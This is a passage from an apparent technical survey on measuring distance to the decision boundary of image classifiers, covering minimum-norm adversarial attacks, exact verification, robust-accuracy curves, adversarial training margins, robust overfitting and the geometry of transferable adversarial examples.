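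The distance along the boundary has a local maximum at (0, 1), so moving slightly along the curve in either direction gets closer to the origin. DeepFool misses these closer points because it solves g = 0 and never compares distances. Checking that the change is perpendicular to the boundary would not reveal the error, since it is perpendicular at all three points. The error is larger in ℓ∞, where DeepFool again reaches (0, 1) but the true margin is 0.618, at (0.618, 0.618).

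The slope argument gives a lower bound for the same example. Within 0.62 of the origin, the gradient of g is never longer than √(4 × 0.62² + 1) = 1.59. So g can rise by at most 0.62 × 1.59 = 0.99, which is not enough to get from −1 to 0. We can therefore place the ℓ2 margin between 0.62 and 1 without computing it exactly.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that crosses the boundary, but it found much smaller changes than the fast gradient sign method. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average change was 2.3 per cent of the image's ℓ2 length with DeepFool and 12 per cent with the fast gradient sign method. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, the figures were 0.19 and 4.7 per cent, so the two methods' estimates of the distance to the same boundary differed 25-fold. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to follow margins during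 training. When it failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again until it succeeded.

### Minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed ball. DeepFool is an early example. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaces the requirement that the label change with a penalty. For a chosen target class t, it minimises

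‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(0, highest other score − score of t).

The penalty f is zero once the target class has the highest score. If its weight c is too small, the best solution to the optimization problem leaves the label unchanged. If c is very large, gradient descent mostly works to change the label and does little to reduce the distance. The attack therefore uses a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds. In tests on MNIST, this c gave a distance within 5 per cent of that for the best c in 70 per cent of cases, and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent of cases. Running the attack with each wrong class as the target and keeping the shortest change gives an estimate of the margin.

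In the parabola example, the search minimizes the squared distance from the origin plus c times the penalty max(0, 1 − x₁² − x₂). For c below 1, the minimum is at (0, c/2), short of the boundary. For c above 1, the minima are at (±0.707, 0.5), the boundary points nearest the origin. A search that starts at the origin still needs a small nudge in the x₁ direction, because the gradient there has no x₁ component.

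Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. If the attack clips a value that has gone far above 1, small changes to the unclipped value have no effect, so its gradient is zero and the pixel gets stuck at 1. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this by writing each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w.

Tuning c for every image takes many steps. Croce and Hein's FAB, described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), instead moves along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the image. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, observe that such attacks need few steps but that each step is relatively expensive. Their own attack, FMN, keeps a ball around the image and alternates two updates:

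1. Change the radius. Before FMN has found an adversarial example, it sets the radius using the linear estimate of the remaining distance. Afterwards it shrinks the radius by a small fraction when the current point has a wrong label and enlarges it when the label is right.
2. Take a gradient step that reduces the correct class's lead, and project the result back onto the ball.

The fraction decreases over the run, so the point crosses the boundary back and forth in smaller and smaller steps. FMN works in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and also in norms that favour changing only a few pixels.

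### Bisection and flip points

Once an attack has found a misclassified point, bisection can shorten the change to the image with little computation. It tests the midpoint between the image and the misclassified point, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024. The same search measures the distance along any chosen direction, including directions at right angles to an attack. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one of the crossings, which may not be the one closest to the image.

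For the same parabola, DeepFool's first step from (1, −1) is (0.4, 0.2), which has length 0.447 and overshoots the boundary. Bisection along that step finds the crossing at a distance of 0.392, and the true margin is 0.390. From the origin, bisection does not improve the estimate because the step does not point toward the nearest boundary point.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compute boundary points directly. They search for the "closest flip point", which is the point nearest to the image where two classes are equally probable and no other class is more probable. Several standard optimisation programs almost always converged to the same point, and some found a closer one for fewer than 5 per cent of images. This agreement suggests, but does not prove, that no closer point exists. The network also had an easier task than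 most, since it only distinguished ships from planes, using 200 numbers to summarise each image.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used these points to test a common shortcut, which estimates the margin as |g|/‖∇g‖₂ at the image without searching for the boundary. The shortcut gave distances too short by a factor of about 2 for images very near the boundary, and by 20 or more for some others. Searching along the gradient's direction until the label changed was much more accurate, giving on average 1.06 times the flip-point distance. For 7 per cent of images, though, the search left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary.

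### Exact search with a verifier

A verifier either finds an input within distance d of a given input that has a different label or proves that none exists. Carlini and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex, which handles networks of ReLU units and uses linear equations and the two states of each unit. They began with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit equal to the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, then narrowed the limits by running Reluplex at distances between them until they were within 0.001 of each other.

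An alternative is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU unit has input z, known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, and output y. The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) describe the unit exactly, with a = 1 when it is on and a = 0 when it is off. A solver can then minimise the distance to an input that the network labels differently. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives a proven lower bound on that distance, and any adversarial example it has found gives an upper bound.

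Exact search takes so much computation that it is limited to small networks. Carlini and colleagues used a network that had fewer than 100 hidden units and labelled MNIST digits with 97 per cent accuracy. They ran the search on ten images with nine target classes each. In ℓ∞, it finished for 38 of the 90 cases on the network with standard training and for 81 on a version with adversarial training. The exact distances were about four times as large on the adversarially trained version.

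In the completed ℓ∞ cases, the Carlini–Wagner attack came within about 12 per cent of the exact minimum on average, but in many instances the exact distance was 30 or 40 per cent shorter. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a local minimum. Random starting points helped little, but a small initial step towards the exact answer was enough for gradient descent to reach it. Several restarts can therefore give the same distance even when it is longer than the true minimum.

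### Robust accuracy as one point on a curve

Each correctly classified test image has a margin d, and each misclassified image is assigned d = 0. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with d > ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots this share against ε. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as ε passes each image's margin. It shows the whole distribution of margins, and the area under it is the average d. Using attack distances in place of the unknown margins gives an upper bound on the curve.

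A benchmark that reports robust accuracy at a single ε omits the rest of the curve. Suppose two networks each label all ten test images correctly. Network A has a margin of 9/255 on six images and 1/255 on four. Network B has a margin of 20/255 on five and 7/255 on five. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy is 60 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. At 6/255, A stays at 60 per cent and B rises to 100 per cent. At 10/255, A falls to zero and B stays at 50 per cent. A ranking at 8/255 puts A first, although B's average margin is more than twice as large.

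Rankings of real models change too. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by ℓ2 robust accuracy over a range of ε, and 17 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in ℓ∞, although only one pair of curves crossed beyond the benchmark's usual ε. The choice of norm matters as much. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first over the whole ℓ∞ curve was sixteenth of 20 in ℓ2.

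A fixed ε also gives poor information about individual images. On one image, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 found an adversarial example at distance 0.494, although the closest flip point was at 0.178. Another image's closest flip point was at 2.14, so an attack with the same limit would fail without measuring that distance.

### When gradients mislead

Gradient masking, which hampered PGD on one of the defences that Croce and Hein tested, also distorts estimates of distance. Replacing g with tanh(10g) in the parabola example keeps the sign the same everywhere, so the boundary and all margins are unchanged. But at the origin tanh(10g) is almost exactly −1 and its gradient is about 0.00000008, so DeepFool's first step is about 12 million long.

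In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) used one-step attacks on networks with no defence to bound the distance to the boundary from points throughout the input space. When training continued long after the test loss had reached its minimum, the computer increasingly rounded gradients to zero at points far from the boundary. This made the attack much less effective there, so a boundary can seem to move farther away only because the network has become more confident.

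Gradients can also be large but point in the wrong direction. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept and make the scores jump, so the gradient at one point gives little information about the scores nearby.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, guards against such failures by combining four attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

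- Two are versions of PGD with an adaptive step size. One maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a ratio, the correct class's lead over its best rival divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 7 and 2 and the first class is correct, the ratio is 3/8, and multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at 3/8. High confidence alone therefore cannot make its gradient vanish.
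- The third is FAB, which searches for a small change instead of a high loss.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image and keeps the alterations that bring the scores closer to an error.

If a gradient-free attack succeeds where gradient-based attacks with the same ε fail, the gradients were misleading. Failure of the gradient-free attack proves little, because random search in thousands of dimensions is slow. Another check is to remove the limit on ε. Some image with a different label always exists, so an attack that still fails is faulty or has no usable gradient.

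### How much the estimates differ

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For attacks that need a fixed ε, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. They used the shortest distance any attack found for each image as the reference, and scored each attack by how close its robust-accuracy curve came to the curve given by these reference distances.

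The scores compress differences in distance. Suppose a network labels every image correctly and the reference distances average 0.2, with a maximum of 1. An attack whose distances average 0.232 then scores 96 per cent, and one whose distances average twice that, 0.464, still scores 67 per cent. The table gives ℓ2 scores on three CIFAR-10 networks. APGD is the adaptive PGD used in AutoAttack.

| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training | k-winners-take-all |
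|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 97.5 | 96.4 | 81.2 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 95.6 | 1.2 |
| APGD | 96.8 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 0.9 |

On the first two networks, the newer attacks nearly agree, and DeepFool's distances are clearly too long. DeepFool also scores lower on the adversarially trained network, so comparing the two networks with DeepFool alone could exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. On the third network, FAB and DeepFool almost completely miss a nearby boundary that APGD finds.

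An attack's score also depends on its implementation. For ImageNet in ℓ2, one library's version of APGD scored 95.9 per cent and the original code scored 36.2. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different loss functions by default. In ℓ1, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, a version that restarted five times used up its budget early and scored 26 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9 for the version that restarted once.

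Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks and compared the combination with AutoAttack on 13 models they had not used to choose it. At the benchmark's usual ε, the combination's estimates of ℓ2 robust accuracy were lower than AutoAttack's by 1.5 percentage points on average. The largest drop was on an ImageNet model, from 20.3 to 15.5 per cent. In ℓ∞, the norm most defences in the comparison trained against, AutoAttack's estimates were lower by 0.2 points on average. The combination contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients.

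## How far the boundary lies, with and without adversarial training

In most measurements, adversarial training increases the average distance from an image to the decision boundary by a factor of two to eight. Some images end up closer to the boundary, and the distance grows less for test images than for training images.

### Margins during training

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 randomly chosen images after every training epoch, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They give detailed results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. They report the same pattern on CIFAR-10 but defer those results to a later version of the paper.

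Before training, when the weights were random, the boundary passed very close to the images. The average margin jumped during the first epoch of standard training and then fell, quickly and then more slowly. Test accuracy kept improving while the margins shrank. Training and test images had about the same margins.

Standard training isn't designed to push the boundary away from the data. It minimizes cross-entropy, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, and confidence can rise without any increase in margin. If we double the weights and the offset of a linear classifier, every score doubles and the loss on correctly classified images falls, but the boundary doesn't move.

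Although that explains why margins need not grow, it doesn't explain why they shrink, and Mickisch and colleagues have no firm explanation either. They doubt that overfitting is the cause, because test error was falling at the same time. They also doubt that the networks lacked capacity, because the same architectures kept larger margins under adversarial training. Vanishing gradients are also an unlikely cause, because Burfitt and colleagues found that these gradients make the boundary seem farther away late in training, not closer.

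For adversarial training, Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average margin stayed fairly high after the first epoch and declined slightly, starting later than in standard training. On MNIST, the margin rose slightly, and the average ℓ2 margin was nearly twice as large as with standard training. The training attack limited changes in ℓ∞, so the benefit seems to have carried over to ℓ2.

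The factor of two may be too high. In the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, DeepFool overestimated distances more on an adversarially trained network than on a standard one. Mądry and colleagues also found that gradient-based attacks overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of their own MNIST network.

Under both kinds of training, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their margins shrank during training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest this is because cross-entropy penalises mistakes, so each update pulls the boundary towards the images on the wrong side. Once the boundary passes one of these images, it is correctly classified but has a margin near zero, which lowers the average margin of correctly classified images. This explains only part of the decline in that average under standard training, because the margins of correctly classified images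 also shrank in general. Under adversarial training, the margins of correctly classified images held steady or grew.

### Exact distances on a small network

DeepFool's distances are upper bounds, so adversarial training may only have made nearby boundary points harder to find. Carlini and colleagues ruled this out for one small MNIST network by computing exact ℓ∞ distances with a verifier.

Each of the 90 cases pairs an image with a wrong class, and the verifier finished on both networks in 35 of them. In those 35 cases, the mean distance to the wrong class was 0.039 for the standard network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, which is 4.2 times as large. An image's margin is the shortest of its distances to the nine wrong classes.

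The Carlini–Wagner attack alone would have given almost the same ratio. Its mean distances in these cases were 0.042 and 0.18, which differ by a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated the distances by a similar proportion on both networks, so the errors nearly cancel in the ratio.

The factor of 4.2 is probably too high for the full set of 90 cases, because on the standard network the verifier tended to finish when the distance was short. If we use the shortest distance that Carlini and colleagues found in each of the 90 cases, whether or not the verifier proved it minimal, adversarial training raises the mean from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3.

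In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the boundary closer, by 12.8 per cent on average. This can happen because the min-max objective lowers an average loss and does not protect each image separately. Carlini and colleagues followed the training method of Mądry and colleagues, who used ε = 0.3 on MNIST. If they trained the small network with the same ε, its boundary moved outward but still cut through many of the ε-balls. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units and may have been too small to do better.

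### A mean distance below ε

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, used DeepFool to measure mean distances to the boundary on CIFAR-10. They tested ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, with 18 and 50 layers.

| Network | Training | Mean ℓ2 distance | Mean ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Standard | 0.179 | 0.023 |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 0.659 | 0.082 |
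| ResNet18 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| ResNet50 | Standard | 0.170 | 0.020 |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 1.373 | 0.162 |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 1.180 | 0.303 |

Garaev and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks has a mean ℓ∞ distance to the boundary below the ε used in its training. Its boundary is also closer than the standard ResNet18's. The other three adversarially trained networks have much larger distances than their standard counterparts.

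A network can have a mean margin below ε and still be fairly robust. Suppose ε is 8/255 and a network labels ten images correctly, four with a margin of 10/255 and six with a margin of 1/255. The mean margin is only 4.6/255, but robust accuracy on these images is 40 per cent. Adversarial training can produce such a mix of large and small margins because it minimises the average loss, its attack may miss some adversarial examples, and it doesn't use the test images.

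The mean margin does limit robust accuracy, though. Garaev and colleagues measured 57 per cent accuracy on this ResNet18 under an ℓ∞ PGD attack. If 57 per cent of images have margins of at least ε, the mean margin must be at least 0.57ε, so a mean of 0.0139 is consistent with that accuracy only if the attack's ε was below about 6/255. At the usual 8/255, no more than 44 per cent of images could be robust.

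In that case the PGD accuracy would be the less reliable figure. Each DeepFool distance comes with an altered image that the network mislabels, but a failed PGD attack doesn't prove that no such image exists. Garaev and colleagues conclude that their result casts doubt on the testing method. The result is weak evidence that ℓ∞ training brings the boundary closer, particularly because the larger network shows the opposite.

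The mean margin of 0.303 for the larger network is too high. It would mean an attacker has to change some pixel by about 77 brightness levels on average. But in another test by Garaev and colleagues, PGD with ε = 0.25 cut this network's accuracy from 87 to 5 per cent, so about 94 per cent of the images it labels correctly have margins below 0.25. Even if all the others had the largest possible margin, 1, the mean would be at most 0.295, and it is probably far lower.

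Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared a wider range of 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They started from images of random noise and used gradient ascent to change each one until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. More robust networks needed larger changes. The squared ℓ2 length of the change ranged from close to zero to about 600 across the networks. For comparison, the expected squared distance between two images of random noise is 512.

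These lengths are upper bounds on the distance to a region where the network classifies confidently, which may lie well beyond the decision boundary. The threshold of 0.9 also makes the comparison uneven. Robust networks typically give a correctly classified test image a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7, while standard networks often give it more than 0.95. Part of the extra distance may therefore reflect the lower confidence of robust networks.

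### Training images and test images

The min-max objective covers only the balls around training images. Suppose inputs are single numbers, ε is 0.1, and the two classes have one training point each, at 0.2 and 0.8. Any boundary between 0.3 and 0.7 separates the two balls. A test point at 0.35, in the same class as the training point at 0.2, has a margin of 0.15 if the boundary is at 0.5, but only 0.05 if the boundary is at 0.4. If the boundary is at 0.32, the test point gets the wrong label.

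Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this gap between training and test images widens late in training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8 per cent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6 per cent by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

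| Images | ε in ℓ∞ | Best robust test accuracy (%) | At the end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

In robust overfitting, the network keeps improving against PGD on the training images but gets worse on other images. In the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, it gets worse on the training images too.

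The simplest remedy is to stop early and keep the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the methods introduced since 2017, which meant that much of the apparent progress had come from choosing when to stop. Choosing the epoch by its test accuracy would be cheating, but they got almost the same result by choosing it on 1,000 held-out training images. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 53.3 per cent for the epoch that did best on the test set.

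Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. When training ran to the end, penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Additional data helped more. After Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier, the smaller network's best robust accuracy rose to 59.8 per cent. Its accuracy varied a lot from epoch to epoch, but it did not overfit severely. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust overfitting disappears completely on CIFAR-10 with the same number of extra images.

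### Distance from the training data

If margins depend on coverage by training images, test images that resemble none of them should be the most vulnerable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this on adversarially trained networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor guide to how similar two images are, so they used the values in a late layer of a network to compute each test image's average distance to its five nearest training images. They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the test images that the network labelled correctly.

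On all three datasets, the attack tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data. The trend on CIFAR-10 was much the same with a layer from a standard or an adversarially trained network, and with distances averaged over five neighbours or 1,000. The correlation does not prove that poor coverage causes the vulnerability. An unusual picture of a cat may be both far from other cats and hard to tell from a dog, and the boundary would then pass close to it anyway.

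Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much the distribution of test images differs from that of training images in each of the three datasets as a whole. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With features from adversarially trained networks, the divergence was 0.046 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.119 for MNIST and 0.571 for CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on 6.4, 9.7 and 37.9 per cent of images respectively. The success rate rose with the divergence, which fits the hypothesis, but the comparison covers only three datasets, each with a different ε.

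Their more direct "blind-spot attack" first makes a harmless change to the contrast or brightness of a test image, then looks for an adversarial example near the changed image. On MNIST, they multiplied each pixel's difference from mid-grey by 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7. The digits looked nearly the same, and the network of Mądry and colleagues still labelled about 98 per cent of them correctly. But at a factor of 0.7, with ε still at 0.3, the attack's success rate rose from 9.7 to 98.6 per cent.

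Zhang and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data, but the MNIST result has a more specific explanation. This network's pixel thresholds work because an attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a black background only to 0.3. At a contrast of 0.9, the background starts at 0.05, so the same attacker can raise it to 0.35. The table sorts the results by the highest value the background can reach, and includes tests in which Zhang and colleagues reduced ε in proportion to the contrast.

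| Contrast | ε | Highest value of a background pixel | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98.6 |

The success rate rises with each row down the table. Zhang and colleagues' six other results, for digits that they also brightened, fit the same order. The pattern also appears in one of their example digits, where the attack needed a change of 0.338 on the original, 0.229 at a contrast of 0.8, and 0.129 after they also raised the brightness by 0.1. The background started at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, so these changes could raise it to about 0.33 or 0.34 each time.

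The boundary therefore lies just outside the balls that training covered, and a small shift of the image removes most of the margin. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the altered digits were hardly any farther from the training data than the originals, so that distance doesn't explain the loss of robustness. The threshold explanation doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, whose images don't have a uniform black background, so the evidence for the coverage hypothesis there is the correlation.

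Zhang and colleagues estimated that about half of CIFAR-10's test images were already in blind spots, and they doubted that any practical amount of training data could cover such varied images. Much larger training sets have since raised robust accuracy considerably. This supports their view that coverage matters but suggests they were too pessimistic about improving it.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

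RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Images | Limit on changes | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
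| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8 per cent accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack. A standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined was 94.8 per cent accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and zero per cent accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255.

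The difference between the last two columns is the share of images that a network labels correctly even though AutoAttack finds the boundary within ε. For the best CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞, this share is 18 per cent, and the model mislabels another 6 per cent without any attack. On ImageNet, the shares are 17 and 21 per cent, so ordinary errors are more common there than errors caused by the attack. The ImageNet test allows changes only half as large, so the two robust accuracies are not directly comparable.

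Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Later models may be missing because nobody submitted them, but the leaderboard shows no evidence of progress in 2025 or 2026.

### What scaling studies predict

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much of the remaining gap larger networks and more data could close. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which they made with image generators of varying quality. For images of a given quality, they fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of the form

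L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. In their fits, E was lower when the artificial images were closer to real ones.

The formula helped them choose better combinations of network size and data. They found that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had. With the same amount of computation, they trained a network less than a third of its size that was about one percentage point more robust. Their best network used 300 million distinct artificial images and reached 73.7 per cent under AutoAttack. The current leader in the ℓ∞ category has the same architecture and is only 1.6 points better.

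The same fits predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90 per cent too, and estimate that reaching it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Their best network took more than 10²¹ operations. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates across so many orders of magnitude, and it assumes the same training method and type of network. Still, it suggests that scaling up the methods of 2024 is not a practical way to close the gap.

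Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, to see why accuracy might level off below 100 per cent. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

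These images violate the condition that the true label stays the same throughout the ε-ball. A network that keeps the original label there counts as robust, although a person would call it wrong. Assuming that people would get the network's other 7,371 images right, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is suggestive, but the sample was small, with only three members of a research team. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the test doesn't show how people would do against changes designed to fool them.

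Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent and the human estimate from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so invalid images do not explain why the network does worse than people, though they can explain why a perfect score is impossible at ε = 8/255.

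## Where adversarial examples lie relative to the boundary

An image's margin doesn't measure how close the boundary is in other directions, or how far beyond the boundary an attack goes. Both affect how one might defend a network. If adversarial examples occupied a few isolated spots near each image, training might remove them one at a time. If they always lay just past the boundary, a program could detect them by checking for a nearby boundary.

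### Isolated pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image would be extremely unlikely to hit. They suggested that these pockets are still so widespread that one lies near almost every image. They compared them to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although every interval contains some. The explanation was tentative, and they said they did not understand well how often adversarial examples occur.

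The comparison can't be literally true of a network whose scores vary continuously. If a wrong class has the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score at every point close enough to it, so every adversarial example past the boundary has a small ball of other adversarial examples around it. The size of these regions has to be measured.

Some of Szegedy and colleagues' own results suggest that the regions containing adversarial examples are not tiny. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set and computed the smallest changes that fooled the first network on the test digits. These changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel, and the second network mislabelled only 5.9 per cent of the altered digits. They then lengthened every change to 0.1 in the same direction. The first network still mislabelled all the digits, so they remained in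 a wrong region well past its boundary. The second network's error rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples fill broad regions because networks behave almost linearly. If the loss is close to linear, any change that points even partly along its gradient raises the loss, and a large enough change crosses the boundary. They tracked the ten class scores of an MNIST network while moving one digit along the fast gradient sign direction. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of distances. This is direct evidence of a continuous region, but only along one line from one image.

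The linear view also explains transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network fools another. Networks trained on the same task may learn similar weights, so the same direction would lower the correct class's score in all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a deep network's adversarial examples to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. In the same comparison, a highly nonlinear classifier, built from units that respond only near particular points, agreed with the deep network only 54.3 per cent of the time.

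In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) lowered classifiers' accuracy by moving images in a direction they found without using any trained network. They computed the average images of the MNIST 3s and 7s, then moved every digit an ℓ2 distance of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the two averages. Accuracy fell from 98 to 39 per cent for a linear classifier, from 99 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network, and from nearly 100 to 76 per cent for a convolutional one. Some images showed a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still read them easily.

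Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, though. Tramèr and colleagues also altered two central pixels in every digit, giving them the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, but a quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixel values, can use it to separate the classes perfectly. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. Two models therefore share adversarial directions only to the extent that they have learned similar patterns.

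### How many directions a flat boundary allows

Even a flat boundary can be close in many directions. If the margin is r, a straight path at an angle θ to the shortest path reaches the boundary at distance r/cos θ, so it gets there within a distance R only if cos θ is at least r/R. The squared cosines between one vector and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (R/r)² perpendicular directions can reach the boundary within R. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this number, rounded down and capped at the dimension of the space, is always attainable. With a margin of 0.1, up to four perpendicular directions can reach the boundary within 0.2, and up to 100 can reach it within 1.

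Several perpendicular changes to an image can each fool a network if they share the gradient equally, so that each points partly along it. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with changes of ℓ2 length 5, or about 0.18 per pixel. On average, 44 perpendicular changes fooled a small fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. For the most vulnerable digits, more than 200 changes fooled the smaller network. With convolutional networks, 15 changes fooled one network and two of these also fooled another.

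One attack takes curvature into account and searches for a second change perpendicular to the first, but it never found one that worked. We would expect this if the boundary were almost flat, because a path perpendicular to the gradient runs parallel to a flat boundary and never meets it.

The count of 44 is less certain than it looks. By the formula, 44 directions at length 5 require a margin of about 0.75. On a similar network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 to the boundary in the adversarial direction, and at that distance the formula would allow only nine directions. The averages need not agree, because digits with very small margins contribute most of the directions. But the method also clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 before testing each change, which alters the change's direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of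 neural network decision boundaries*, repeated this step on 100 MNIST digits and found that no two of the clipped changes were exactly perpendicular.

### Random subspaces

The same geometry explains why Fawzi and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary within a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space is about √(d/m) times the margin. Such a subspace captures about m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the direction in it best aligned with the shortest path to the boundary has a cosine of about √(m/d) with that path. Dividing the margin by this cosine gives the distance.

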